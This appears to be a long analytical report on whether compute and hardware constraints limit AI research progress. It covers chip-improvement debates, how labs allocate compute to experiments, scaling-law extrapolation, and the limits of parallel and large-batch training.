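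| What limits the expansion | Size of a lab's investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

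From these estimates, Epoch AI concluded that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but the growing delays, which accumulate from one stage to the next, would push the date to about 2035. In that case, labs would have to run fewer or smaller experiments.

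Epoch AI was less certain about the size of the effect than about its direction, and allowed that each tenfold increase might add only four months. It also noted that the Colossus data centre in Memphis was an exception to its figures, because Musk's company built it in 122 days when a project of that size would normally take one to two years.

So far the predicted slowdown hasn't appeared in the leading labs' spending or construction. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At the 2.2-fold rate, its 2026 budget would have been about $36 billion, but it committed $50 billion. The largest data centre in September 2024 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, while Colossus 2, the largest in November 2026, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. The 2025 analysis also forecast Meta's Hyperion site in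 Louisiana for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

The lead times were about right. Gigawatt sites have taken 2.1 years, at the low end of the two to three years in the table. The mistake seems to have been assuming that investors would wait for one stage to pay off before ordering the next. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD chips over several generations, a year before the first gigawatt was due. If companies start new projects while earlier ones are still under construction, total compute can grow quickly even if each project takes years.

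The argument could still prove right later. The longest delay in the table applies to a lab investing $300 billion, six times OpenAI's budget for 2026, and a new fab can't add much supply before 2030 unless someone starts it soon. Because the industry orders far ahead, many of the data centres that will open in 2028 are already under construction or on order. If investors lost confidence in 2027, growth in the supply of compute might not slow until a year or two later.

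### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of chips

All of these projections assume that chips keep improving, but Tim Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that the latest graphics chips were essentially the last generation to bring a significant improvement. Dettmers is a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods that let AI models run with less precise numbers.

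He starts his case by noting that a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and that fetching takes longer the farther the data must travel. Smaller transistors greatly improve arithmetic but help much less with moving data. He wrote that memory already takes up nearly all the area of a chip, and that engineers could easily add far more arithmetic units than memory could supply with data.

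Dettmers then argued that performance per cost reached its natural limit around 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once. Designers added faster memory and circuits specialised for the matrix multiplication that neural networks rely on. They also reduced the precision of numbers from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4, and each halving roughly doubles how many operations a chip can do. His own research suggests that going below 4 bits brings trade-offs instead of clear gains. Engineers can still improve how chips work together within a rack, but he expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

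He believes steady progress in AI requires exponentially growing resources. While chips improved exponentially, labs could make steady progress with roughly linear increases in spending. Without that improvement, spending must rise exponentially, and he expected scaling to last "maybe one, maybe two more years".

Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that AI companies waste most of the computing power they already have. Large training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often achieve about 20% of their chips' theoretical peak, and systems answering users often achieve less than 10%. Better software and training with 4-bit numbers could therefore greatly improve performance on the same hardware. He added that the models of late 2025 were trained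 on older chips, so they didn't yet show what clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips could do.

Fu's reply leaves much of Dettmers's case intact, since chips could stop improving and still have unused capacity. Even raising utilisation from 20% to an impossible 100% would only multiply useful compute fivefold, which is less than two years of growth at the current rate of 2.5-fold a year. And if chips reach only 20% of their peak because data reaches them too slowly, the idle time is partly due to the physical limit that Dettmers describes, and better software will recover only some of it.

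Measured prices count against Dettmers's claim about 2018. Epoch AI's figures for calculation per dollar correct for precision by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision shows no gain. On this measure, chips sold in 2025 still gave 91% more performance per dollar than those sold in 2024. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, although the specialised matrix circuits on Dettmers's list of one-time features contributed to that gain.

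His argument is stronger for the underlying silicon. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, calculated that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, does only 14% more 16-bit arithmetic per unit of silicon area than the previous generation. Nvidia got most of the extra performance by using more silicon and lower precision. Buyers still got nearly twice as much performance per dollar from the first Blackwell systems as from H100s. This may be because Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin, so performance per dollar can improve much faster than the silicon does. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys about 2.5 times as much computation as a dollar spent on GB300s, largely because Google pays close to the cost of production. Competition could lower Nvidia's prices and close some of that gap, but this would be a one-time gain.

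Memory has improved faster than one might expect from Dettmers's argument. Epoch AI built an index of how well hardware runs AI agents, which covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. World capacity on that index grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone. Such gains may come from the rack-level engineering that Dettmers expected to continue until 2026 or 2027. If so, the next two years will be a better test of his view.

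### What they imply for 2027 to 2030

Dettmers's and Fu's arguments translate roughly into different growth rates, though neither published year-by-year forecasts. The table compares the useful calculation from chips sold in 2030 with that from chips sold in 2027. In Dettmers's case, calculation per dollar stops improving, while in Fu's it keeps growing 49% a year and software doubles utilisation from 20% to 40%.

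| Assumption about chips | If spending stays flat | If spending grows 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dettmers: no further improvement | 1× | 5× |
| Recent trend: 49% a year | 3× | 16× |
| Fu: recent trend and doubled utilisation | 7× | 31× |

Continued growth in spending multiplies the result by about five, and continued improvement in chips by about three. Dettmers expects the payoff from scaling to shrink, so an investor who agreed with him would probably also spend less, which makes the low end of his row more likely.

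Nvidia's Rubin chip will be the first good test of Dettmers's view that an earlier generation was the last important one. SemiAnalysis reported from Nvidia's specifications that a Rubin chip would do more than three times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the B300. If its price rises much less than threefold, calculation per dollar will have improved again. Much of the benefit depends on whether labs can train with 4-bit numbers, which they may need time to learn. Epoch AI found that earlier number formats took three to four years to spread. Counting from the first large Blackwell sales in late 2024, 4-bit training would become common in about 2028.

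### AI that helps design chips

AI itself could keep chips improving. OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 18, 2026) reports improving parts of AMD's flagship graphics chip by up to 14% on a combined measure of power use, performance and silicon area. AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised these parts. OpenAI's model rewrote the code that describes the chip's circuits, then used engineering software from Synopsys to check that each new version behaved exactly like the old one. OpenAI equates the result, achieved in less than five months, with about a year of ordinary progress. AMD also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in key parts of its next flagship general-purpose processor.

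Earlier models helped design Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip for running trained models. The engineers began using them in early 2025 with o3-mini, which was weak by current standards, and reduced logic circuit area by about 13% in one major unit and 10% in another. One redesigned multiplier took up 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. These savings carried over to the manufactured chip. In separate tests on two small open-source processors, newer models generally produced faster designs, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both.

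A 14% gain is small compared with the trend in chip prices. Even if it applied to a whole chip and lowered the cost of calculation by the same proportion, it would equal about four months of progress at 49% a year. The effect on a whole chip is probably smaller, because the model improved particular blocks of circuits and, if Dettmers is right, most of a chip's area is memory. Smaller circuits are still useful while fabs are short of capacity, because they let a manufacturer get more computing power from each wafer. AI could have a larger effect by shortening the design process, which would bring new generations to market more often.

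Once a chip is designed, it still takes months to deploy widely. OpenAI took nine months to get Jalapeño from design to production and unveiled it in June 2026, when engineering samples were already running real workloads. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports that OpenAI expected small deployments around the end of 2026 and a broader rollout in 2027. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, from the analyst firm Futurum, lists the work that remains after the design is finished: testing the silicon, reducing the share of faulty chips, integrating the chips into complete systems and developing the software further.

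AMD included some of the model's changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing and saved others for later versions. On a schedule like Jalapeño's, the first of these chips would reach data centres in large numbers in late 2027 at the earliest. They would then make up only part of a lab's fleet, because cloud contracts keep older chips in service for years. Jalapeño's direct effect on research will also be limited. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI did not design it for training, though using it to serve customers could free other chips for experiments.

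AI can improve the software on existing chips much sooner, since this doesn't require waiting for a factory, and that supports Fu's side of the argument. In a January 2026 debate with Dettmers, summarised in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu argued that AI agents could already write kernels, the low-level programs that control how a graphics chip calculates. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the total cost of serving its models by 20% through better software.

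## What AI experiments cost and which ideas must be tested at large scale

How much a lab's growth helps its experiments depends on the share of compute that goes to them. Companies rarely publish that share, but investor documents and stock market filings from the past two years reveal a good deal about OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller Chinese companies.

### How labs divide their compute

The most detailed estimate covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started with documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, as reported by The Information and The New York Times. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for *inference* (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted the full $2 billion for 2024. It couldn't tell how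 OpenAI separated research from training, so it combined them into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For GPT-4o, Sora Turbo and the other models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025, it estimated the FLOP used in training and converted them to dollars. The final runs came to about $500 million, which was a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute and 7% of its spending on all compute.

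GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $500 million, and its cost is uncertain. It comes to about $430 million with assumptions near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, and $1.2 billion with every assumption at the top of its range, which is still less than a quarter of spending on R&D compute. The budget figures could also be wrong, because the documents included projections for the last quarter of the year. But the figures are consistent with the audited accounts described in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. These show that in 2024 OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D, including salaries, and $2.65 billion on providing its products. Both totals are large enough to include Epoch AI's estimates.

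OpenAI spent at most the remaining $4.5 billion of R&D compute on experiments, and the company's own categories give a much lower figure. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses a reported ratio of one dollar of research compute to three of training compute, which would make experiments a quarter of the R&D total. But the models OpenAI released account for only about $500 million of its $3 billion training budget, so most of that budget must have paid for something other than final runs.

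Spending also overstates how much computation goes into experiments. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them, while engineers try to keep the chips in use throughout a final training run.

Other companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one model, Hailuo 02, and would be about 12% without the Hailuo models. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

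Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can copy what the leaders have learned. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and each estimate is very uncertain.

The balance between R&D and serving customers varies much more:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
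| OpenAI, 2025 | Not separately reported | Not separately reported | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | About $6 billion or more | Less than $3 billion | Over two-thirds |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. R&D's share looks somewhat higher in the company's accounts. According to TechSpot, R&D spending rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, and the cost of providing OpenAI's products rose to $7.5 billion. If that $10.59 billion all went on compute and the $7.5 billion all went on inference, R&D's share of compute spending was nearly 60%. By either estimate, R&D's share fell from about three-quarters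 in 2024.

Epoch AI took its 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports, and the company's prospectus later showed that they were close. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure that year, compared with $6.8 billion in the table. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with less than a third estimated to have gone on serving customers. The rest includes Anthropic's own use of its models, so some of it paid for AI workers instead of experiments. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, so a lab can gain customers very quickly and still keep most of its compute for R&D.

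### From small tests to large ones

Each of Hugging Face's tests for SmolLM3 used eight H100s for about a day and a half, which cost roughly $600 at $2 per chip-hour. A lab could run more than 700,000 such tests for the price of GPT-4.5's final training run. An idea that passes such a test may still fail in a model that costs thousands of times more, so labs usually test in stages.

Researchers try many ideas on small models and drop most of them. They test the rest in a smaller number of medium-sized runs to check that the ideas still help and that they work together. Before the final run, a lab may do a handful of training runs near frontier scale, often called derisking runs, to catch problems that appear only in very large models.

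Labs don't publish how they divide experiment compute among these stages, but a hypothetical budget shows how much the number of tests can differ between them. Suppose a lab spends nine times as much on experiments as on its largest training run, which was roughly OpenAI's ratio in 2024 if everything except final runs counts as an experiment. If the lab divides that budget equally among three sizes of test, it can run 3,000 tests at a thousandth of the largest run's scale, 150 at a fiftieth and six at half.

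Researchers connect the stages with *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as training compute grows. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−α)

where L is the error in predicting text, C is training compute and L₀ is the error that would remain however much compute the lab used. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. Researchers train several small models of different sizes, find the values of a and α that fit the results, and extend the curve to the size they want to build.

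They can also fit a curve to each of two methods and compare them. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match the old one. If both methods have the same α, the gain is the same at every scale, and a small test can measure it. If the new method has a larger exponent, the gain grows with the compute of the old method:

gain ∝ C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

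For example, if the old exponent is 0.8 times the new one, every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about four. A new method could then need twice as much compute as the old one at a thousandth of frontier scale, but half as much at frontier scale. A lab that tested it only at the small scale would reject it.

### Where predictions from small tests fail

Scaling laws once misled the field about how to use extra compute. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues fitted them to small models and concluded that developers should use extra compute mostly to make models larger, and less to add training text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Later researchers traced the mistake to three causes: Kaplan's models were small, his parameter counts left out the parameters that represent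 words, and the warm-up period at the start of training was the same length for every model.

The two recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, so more tests at those sizes wouldn't have revealed the problem. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that, at the scale of 2023's models, switching to the newer recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much compute. They don't know how many developers had followed the old one.

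Testing ideas separately can also exaggerate their combined benefit. When Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time and multiplied the gains, they got a 21.7-fold reduction in compute. A model with all the improvements reduced compute only 7.9-fold. Some of the changes presumably fixed the same weakness, so each helped less once another was in place. A lab can avoid this error by testing each idea on top of the earlier ones, as Hugging Face did, but then it can't run all the tests at the same time.

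Scaling laws for text prediction also don't show how to scale *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem solver. Epoch AI found that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively. That suggests OpenAI didn't yet know how to do this reliably, even though it could afford the chips.

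### When the largest run grows faster than the lab

Whether a growing lab can run more experiments depends on how large the experiments have to be. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's compute triples each year and the compute used in its largest training run quadruples. Experiments get a constant share of the lab's compute, which at the start is enough for either 1,000 small tests or one frontier-scale test.

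| Year | Lab's compute | Largest run | Fixed-size tests it can afford | Frontier-scale tests it can afford | One fixed-size test compared with the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1,000 | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| 1 | 3× | 4× | 3,000 | 0.75 | 1/4,000 |
| 2 | 9× | 16× | 9,000 | 0.56 | 1/16,000 |
| 3 | 27× | 64× | 27,000 | 0.42 | 1/64,000 |

Each year, the number of fixed-size tests the lab can run triples, while the number it can run at frontier scale, or at any fixed fraction of that scale such as a hundredth, falls by a quarter. After three years, the lab can run 27 times as many small tests, but it must extrapolate each result 64 times further to predict what will happen in its largest model.

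Better algorithms make both large and small runs more efficient, so they don't remove this problem if the lab uses them to make its largest model more capable. Better extrapolation helps, because researchers could test as many ideas as before if they learned to predict frontier results from tests that shrank by a quarter each year relative to the largest run.

A lab couldn't follow this path for long. If its final run started at 10% of R&D compute, it would use 24% after three years and all of it after about eight. The share left for experiments would shrink, so even the number of small tests would grow more slowly than the table shows. At some point the lab would have to limit the size of its largest run, which is set by the lab's choice rather than by hardware growth.

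Recent growth rates have been more favorable to experiments than those in the example. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so devoting a steady share of it to experiments would have kept the number of frontier-scale tests about level. But its final training run shrank between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, while its projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. It could therefore afford more experiments at the scale of its newest model.

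Spending has kept rising since then. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year, and its compute should grow faster than its spending because chips are improving.

The example would become more relevant if the labs' computing power could no longer grow faster than the world's total. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If a lab's computing power grew only at that rate while its largest run grew fourfold a year, the number of frontier-scale tests it could run would fall by about a sixth each year. But the number it could run at any fixed size would keep growing, so it could eventually run many tests even at a large size.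 Epoch AI calculates that a lab with the equivalent of one million H100s, fewer than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, could run dozens of GPT-4-size training runs at once.

### How much compute past ideas needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. All 36 were used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each one, he estimated the total compute used to develop it, in FLOP, and the speed of the hardware.

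He then asked which improvements developers could still have made under various limits. About half would still have been possible with compute capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, or with hardware capped at eight H100s, which is what Hugging Face used for each of its small tests. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Among the improvements that used significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, which is slower than the recent growth in the leading labs' compute. If both trends continued, a lab whose experiment compute tripled each year could run 50% more of these projects each year than the year before.

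Barnett's method could underestimate or overestimate the compute needed to develop an idea. His list contains only ideas that worked well enough to reach a major model, but labs also use compute to test ideas that fail. Developers may also have used more compute than they needed, since researchers with thousands of chips may run larger tests than they would with eight. Counting improvements also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a new architecture.

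### How much the benefits depend on scale

An analysis of hundreds of language models estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with different combinations of old and new methods and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same error.

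Most of the individual changes saved less than half the compute. These included better ways to track word order, keep signals inside the network at a stable size and adjust the network's parameters. At small scale, all the changes the team tested together cut compute by less than a factor of 10. With published estimates for other improvements included, the total was still below a factor of 100, far short of 22,000.

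The team then compared models of different sizes to see whether some gains grow with scale. They trained *transformers*, the kind of network behind today's language models, and *LSTMs*, an older kind that processes text one step at a time. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a relatively high error level, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, which takes more compute. Based on the fitted curves, the ratio is about 77 for the largest models of 2017.

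The changes made to transformers after 2017, by contrast, gave a roughly constant advantage as models grew. A modern transformer and one with most of those changes removed improved at nearly the same rate with size.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2023 compute levels and could explain a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling for 3.7, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the explained gain. The total is less than a sixth of the 22,000-fold estimate, but the team cites an argument that biases in the historical data may have inflated that estimate about tenfold.

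This result depends on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues estimated gains at 2023's frontier from differences in slope between tiny models, the largest of which had about a hundredth as many parameters as SmolLM3, a model small enough to run on a phone. Kaplan's team had gone wrong by extending trends from models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues' total also excludes improvements in training data and in tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, because the available estimates were too uncertain.

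Other evidence gives the finding some support. Sanderson and colleagues suggested in 2025 that major changes, such as the move to transformers, might bring larger gains at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues report that Sanderson's team estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain from that move at about 10^19 FLOP, compared with roughly 1.7-fold from smaller components such as rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order. In the analysis behind the 22,000-fold figure, transformers account for a 60-fold gain. Both estimates indicate that the gain was large by 2017, but they don't establish how much it grew afterwards. But some earlier studies found little difference between architectures in how fast error falls with scale.

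### Finding an idea and measuring its value

Barnett's and Gundlach's results are compatible, even though Barnett's seem to show that researchers can make progress with little compute and Gundlach's that they need a lot. The results differ because Barnett counted ideas and Gundlach measured their benefits. A small test may be enough to discover a good idea without showing how valuable it will become.

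Transformers are the clearest example. They already beat LSTMs in Gundlach's smallest models, so researchers with very few chips could have chosen the right architecture. But they might have expected it to save only eightfold in compute, when Gundlach estimates that the eventual saving was several hundredfold. That error matters when switching to a new method takes a lot of work. A lab might not rebuild its training software for a small gain, and it might give up on an idea that shows no gain until the models are larger.

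If most useful ideas help as much in large models as in small ones, a lab can find them with thousands of small tests, and extra hardware will speed up the search. If many useful ideas look worthless at small scale, the lab will have to test unpromising ideas in larger models, where it can run far fewer experiments. Neither study shows how common such useful ideas are. Barnett catalogued ideas that developers had adopted and Gundlach studied successful ones, so both would miss an idea that researchers abandoned after a misleading small test.

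Gundlach's results also complicate the claim that more hardware speeds up algorithmic progress by letting labs run more experiments. According to these results, much of the measured progress came from using an existing idea in ever larger models. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and its advantage over the LSTM kept growing as training runs grew, without further discoveries. If training runs had stopped growing, measured progress would have slowed even if researchers had kept finding new ideas at the same rate.

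This also makes the rate of progress depend on the scale at which one measures it. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach's estimates as 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which compound to about 58-fold and 9,500-fold over ten years. A forecaster who uses the frontier rate assumes that training compute will keep growing, even if they treat algorithms and hardware as separate sources of progress.

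Both studies cover only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for progress across all stages of development, so the total is uncertain. If the higher estimate is right, much of the recent progress came from ideas that neither study examined.

Some improvements can be tested without a large training run. An engineer who rewrites a kernel can measure its speed and check its output on a few chips within minutes. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that takes few resources to check, such as making finished models run faster, than with new architectures. This would let AI researchers make progress without much experiment compute, but the progress might not last long, because some of these improvements have limited room to grow. For example, a kernel that already runs at half its maximum possible speed can only get twice as fast.

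## Running experiments in parallel and waiting for their results

A larger compute budget lets a lab run more experiments at once, but it doesn't make each result arrive sooner. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas, and testing each one takes 1,000 chips for a week. If the ideas are independent, a lab with 10,000 chips can test them all in ten weeks, and a lab with 100,000 chips can do it in one. But if ten of the ideas form a chain, where researchers can't design each test until they have seen the result of the previous one, those ten tests take ten weeks at either lab.

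| Chips | Tests the lab can run at once | 100 independent ideas | 10 ideas that each depend on the last result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 week | 10 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 week | 10 weeks |

The lab with a million chips leaves at least 900,000 of them idle. It can beat these times only by spreading each test over more than 1,000 chips, and adding chips shortens a test only up to a point.

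### Waiting for chips

On a cluster that many researchers share, a test can spend longer in the queue than it takes to run. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a set of models for planning AI infrastructure, estimates the delay with a standard queueing model. If jobs arrive at random, all take equally long and run one at a time, the average wait is

wait = job length × u / (2 × (1 − u))

where u is the fraction of the time that the cluster is busy. A job waits for half its own length when the cluster is busy 50% of the time, for twice its length at 80%, and for 9.5 times its length at 95%. For a test that takes a day and a half, like Hugging Face's, that means three days at 80% and two weeks at 95%.

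A lab near full capacity can therefore shorten its waits a lot by adding a little hardware. If it adds 19% more chips and submits no extra work, the cluster goes from 95% busy to 80%, and the average wait drops from two weeks to about three days. Real clusters run many jobs side by side and let urgent ones jump the queue, so waits are usually shorter than this, but they still climb steeply near full capacity. The improvement lasts only until researchers fill the new chips with more tests, and OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher suggests that they do.

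### How far one run can spread

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training software calculates how to adjust every parameter to reduce the errors on that batch. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so two steps can't run at the same time. But a lab with more chips can process a larger batch in each step. Averaging over more text makes each adjustment more reliable, so the adjustments can be larger and training needs fewer steps.

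Training with larger batches on more chips can work very well. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which Goyal and colleagues trained an image-recognition network in one hour on 256 chips instead of 29 hours on 8. They used a batch 32 times as large and a thirty-second as many steps, and the network was just as accurate.

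Eventually the adjustment is already reliable, and more text barely improves it. Researchers call the batch size where this starts to happen the *critical batch size*. McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for it in 2018:

K(B) = K_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

Here K(B) is the number of steps needed to reach a given performance with batch size B, K_min is the number needed with an unlimited batch size, and B_crit is the critical batch size. The number of steps times the batch size is the total amount of text processed, which determines how much computation is needed.

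| Batch size | Steps, compared with the minimum | Text processed, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the critical size | 11× | 1.1× |
| The critical size | 2× | 2× |
| Ten times the critical size | 1.1× | 11× |

Suppose a lab adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so that each step takes the same time. Moving from the first row to the second takes ten times as many chips and makes training 5.5 times as fast. Another tenfold increase in chips makes training only 1.8 times as fast as in the second row.

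Li and colleagues found a similar turning point in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model until it scored 77% on competition mathematics. With 128 problems per step, this took 120 steps. With 1,024 problems, it took 15 steps and the same total number of answers. Doubling the batch again to 2,048 problems only reduced this to 12 steps and required 60% more answers. On the same hardware, training took 11.9 hours with 128 problems per step, 8.4 hours with 1,024 and 14.7 hours with 2,048.

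Those gains also required the team to change the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is. When they doubled the batch from 128 to 256 problems without changing the learning rate, training took 42% longer. A lab that spreads a run over more chips may therefore need extra tests to find settings that suit the larger batch.

The opposite mistake is to use a batch meant for a large cluster on a small one. Hewlett Packard Enterprise describes training Llama 3.1 405B to a set quality target on a single rack of chips in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of statements from companies in a training-speed competition. Shortening the warm-up phase cut the training time from 475 minutes to 158, and also using a smaller batch cut it to 50. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) warns that the largest batch the hardware can handle may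 not be the best one.

Long training runs can use more chips than short ones. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training text, not on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as a critical batch of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens. That is about 390,000 tokens for a run on 1 billion tokens and 3.4 million for a run on 100 billion. The longer run can use about nine times as many chips, but it needs about eleven times as many steps, so it takes longer however much hardware the lab has.

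The critical batch size also changes during a run. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that Merrill and colleagues found that it starts small, grows rapidly and then levels off. A lab can therefore add chips partway through a long run. A short experiment may spend much of its time in the early phase, when extra chips help least.

### Communication between chips

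Chips training one model together must constantly exchange results. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) reports that a training step for Llama 3.1 405B took 1.27 seconds on a cluster of 8,192 chips in Microsoft's Azure cloud. All the chips must finish a step before the next can start, so faster chips wait for the slowest one. Chips can exchange some messages while they calculate, but must wait for others before starting the next calculation. Azure's engineers sent most of the messages that chips must wait for over the fast links within each rack, and communication between racks added only about 0.02 seconds to a step.

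Each step took almost exactly as long on 7,168 chips as on 8,192. The extra chips processed more text per step, so they saved time only to the extent that the larger batch reduced the number of steps.

In the same competition, the cloud company CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to the benchmark's quality target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 chips, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. The first doubling of chips sped up training 1.8 times, but the second only 1.5 times. The largest cluster used 46% more total chip time than the smallest, though CoreWeave calls the scaling near-linear. The published times don't show how much of the extra chip time came from communication and how much from larger batches.

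Other teams report smaller losses. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open language model. Communication became the main bottleneck because the chips exchanged many small messages, each with a fixed delay. After the team combined messages and made other changes, training ran at about 80% of ideal efficiency on 4,096 chips. NVIDIA reports that increasing the number of chips tenfold, from 512 to 5,120, made training Llama 3.1 405B 8.5 times as fast, an efficiency of 85%.

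If each test in the opening example scaled that well, it would take about 20 hours on 10,000 chips instead of a week on 1,000. The lab with a million chips could then test all 100 independent ideas in a day. The chain of ten would take about eight days, even on the smallest cluster, since it needs only 10,000 chips at a time. Tests of small models on little text would probably speed up less, because their critical batch sizes are smaller.

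Adding chips also cannot shorten a step indefinitely. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, point out that each layer of the network needs the output of the layer before it, so the calculations within a step must follow an order. They estimate that each calculation takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time to start it and to pass messages between chips. For a model with 100 blocks of layers, that adds up to at least 3.6 milliseconds per step.

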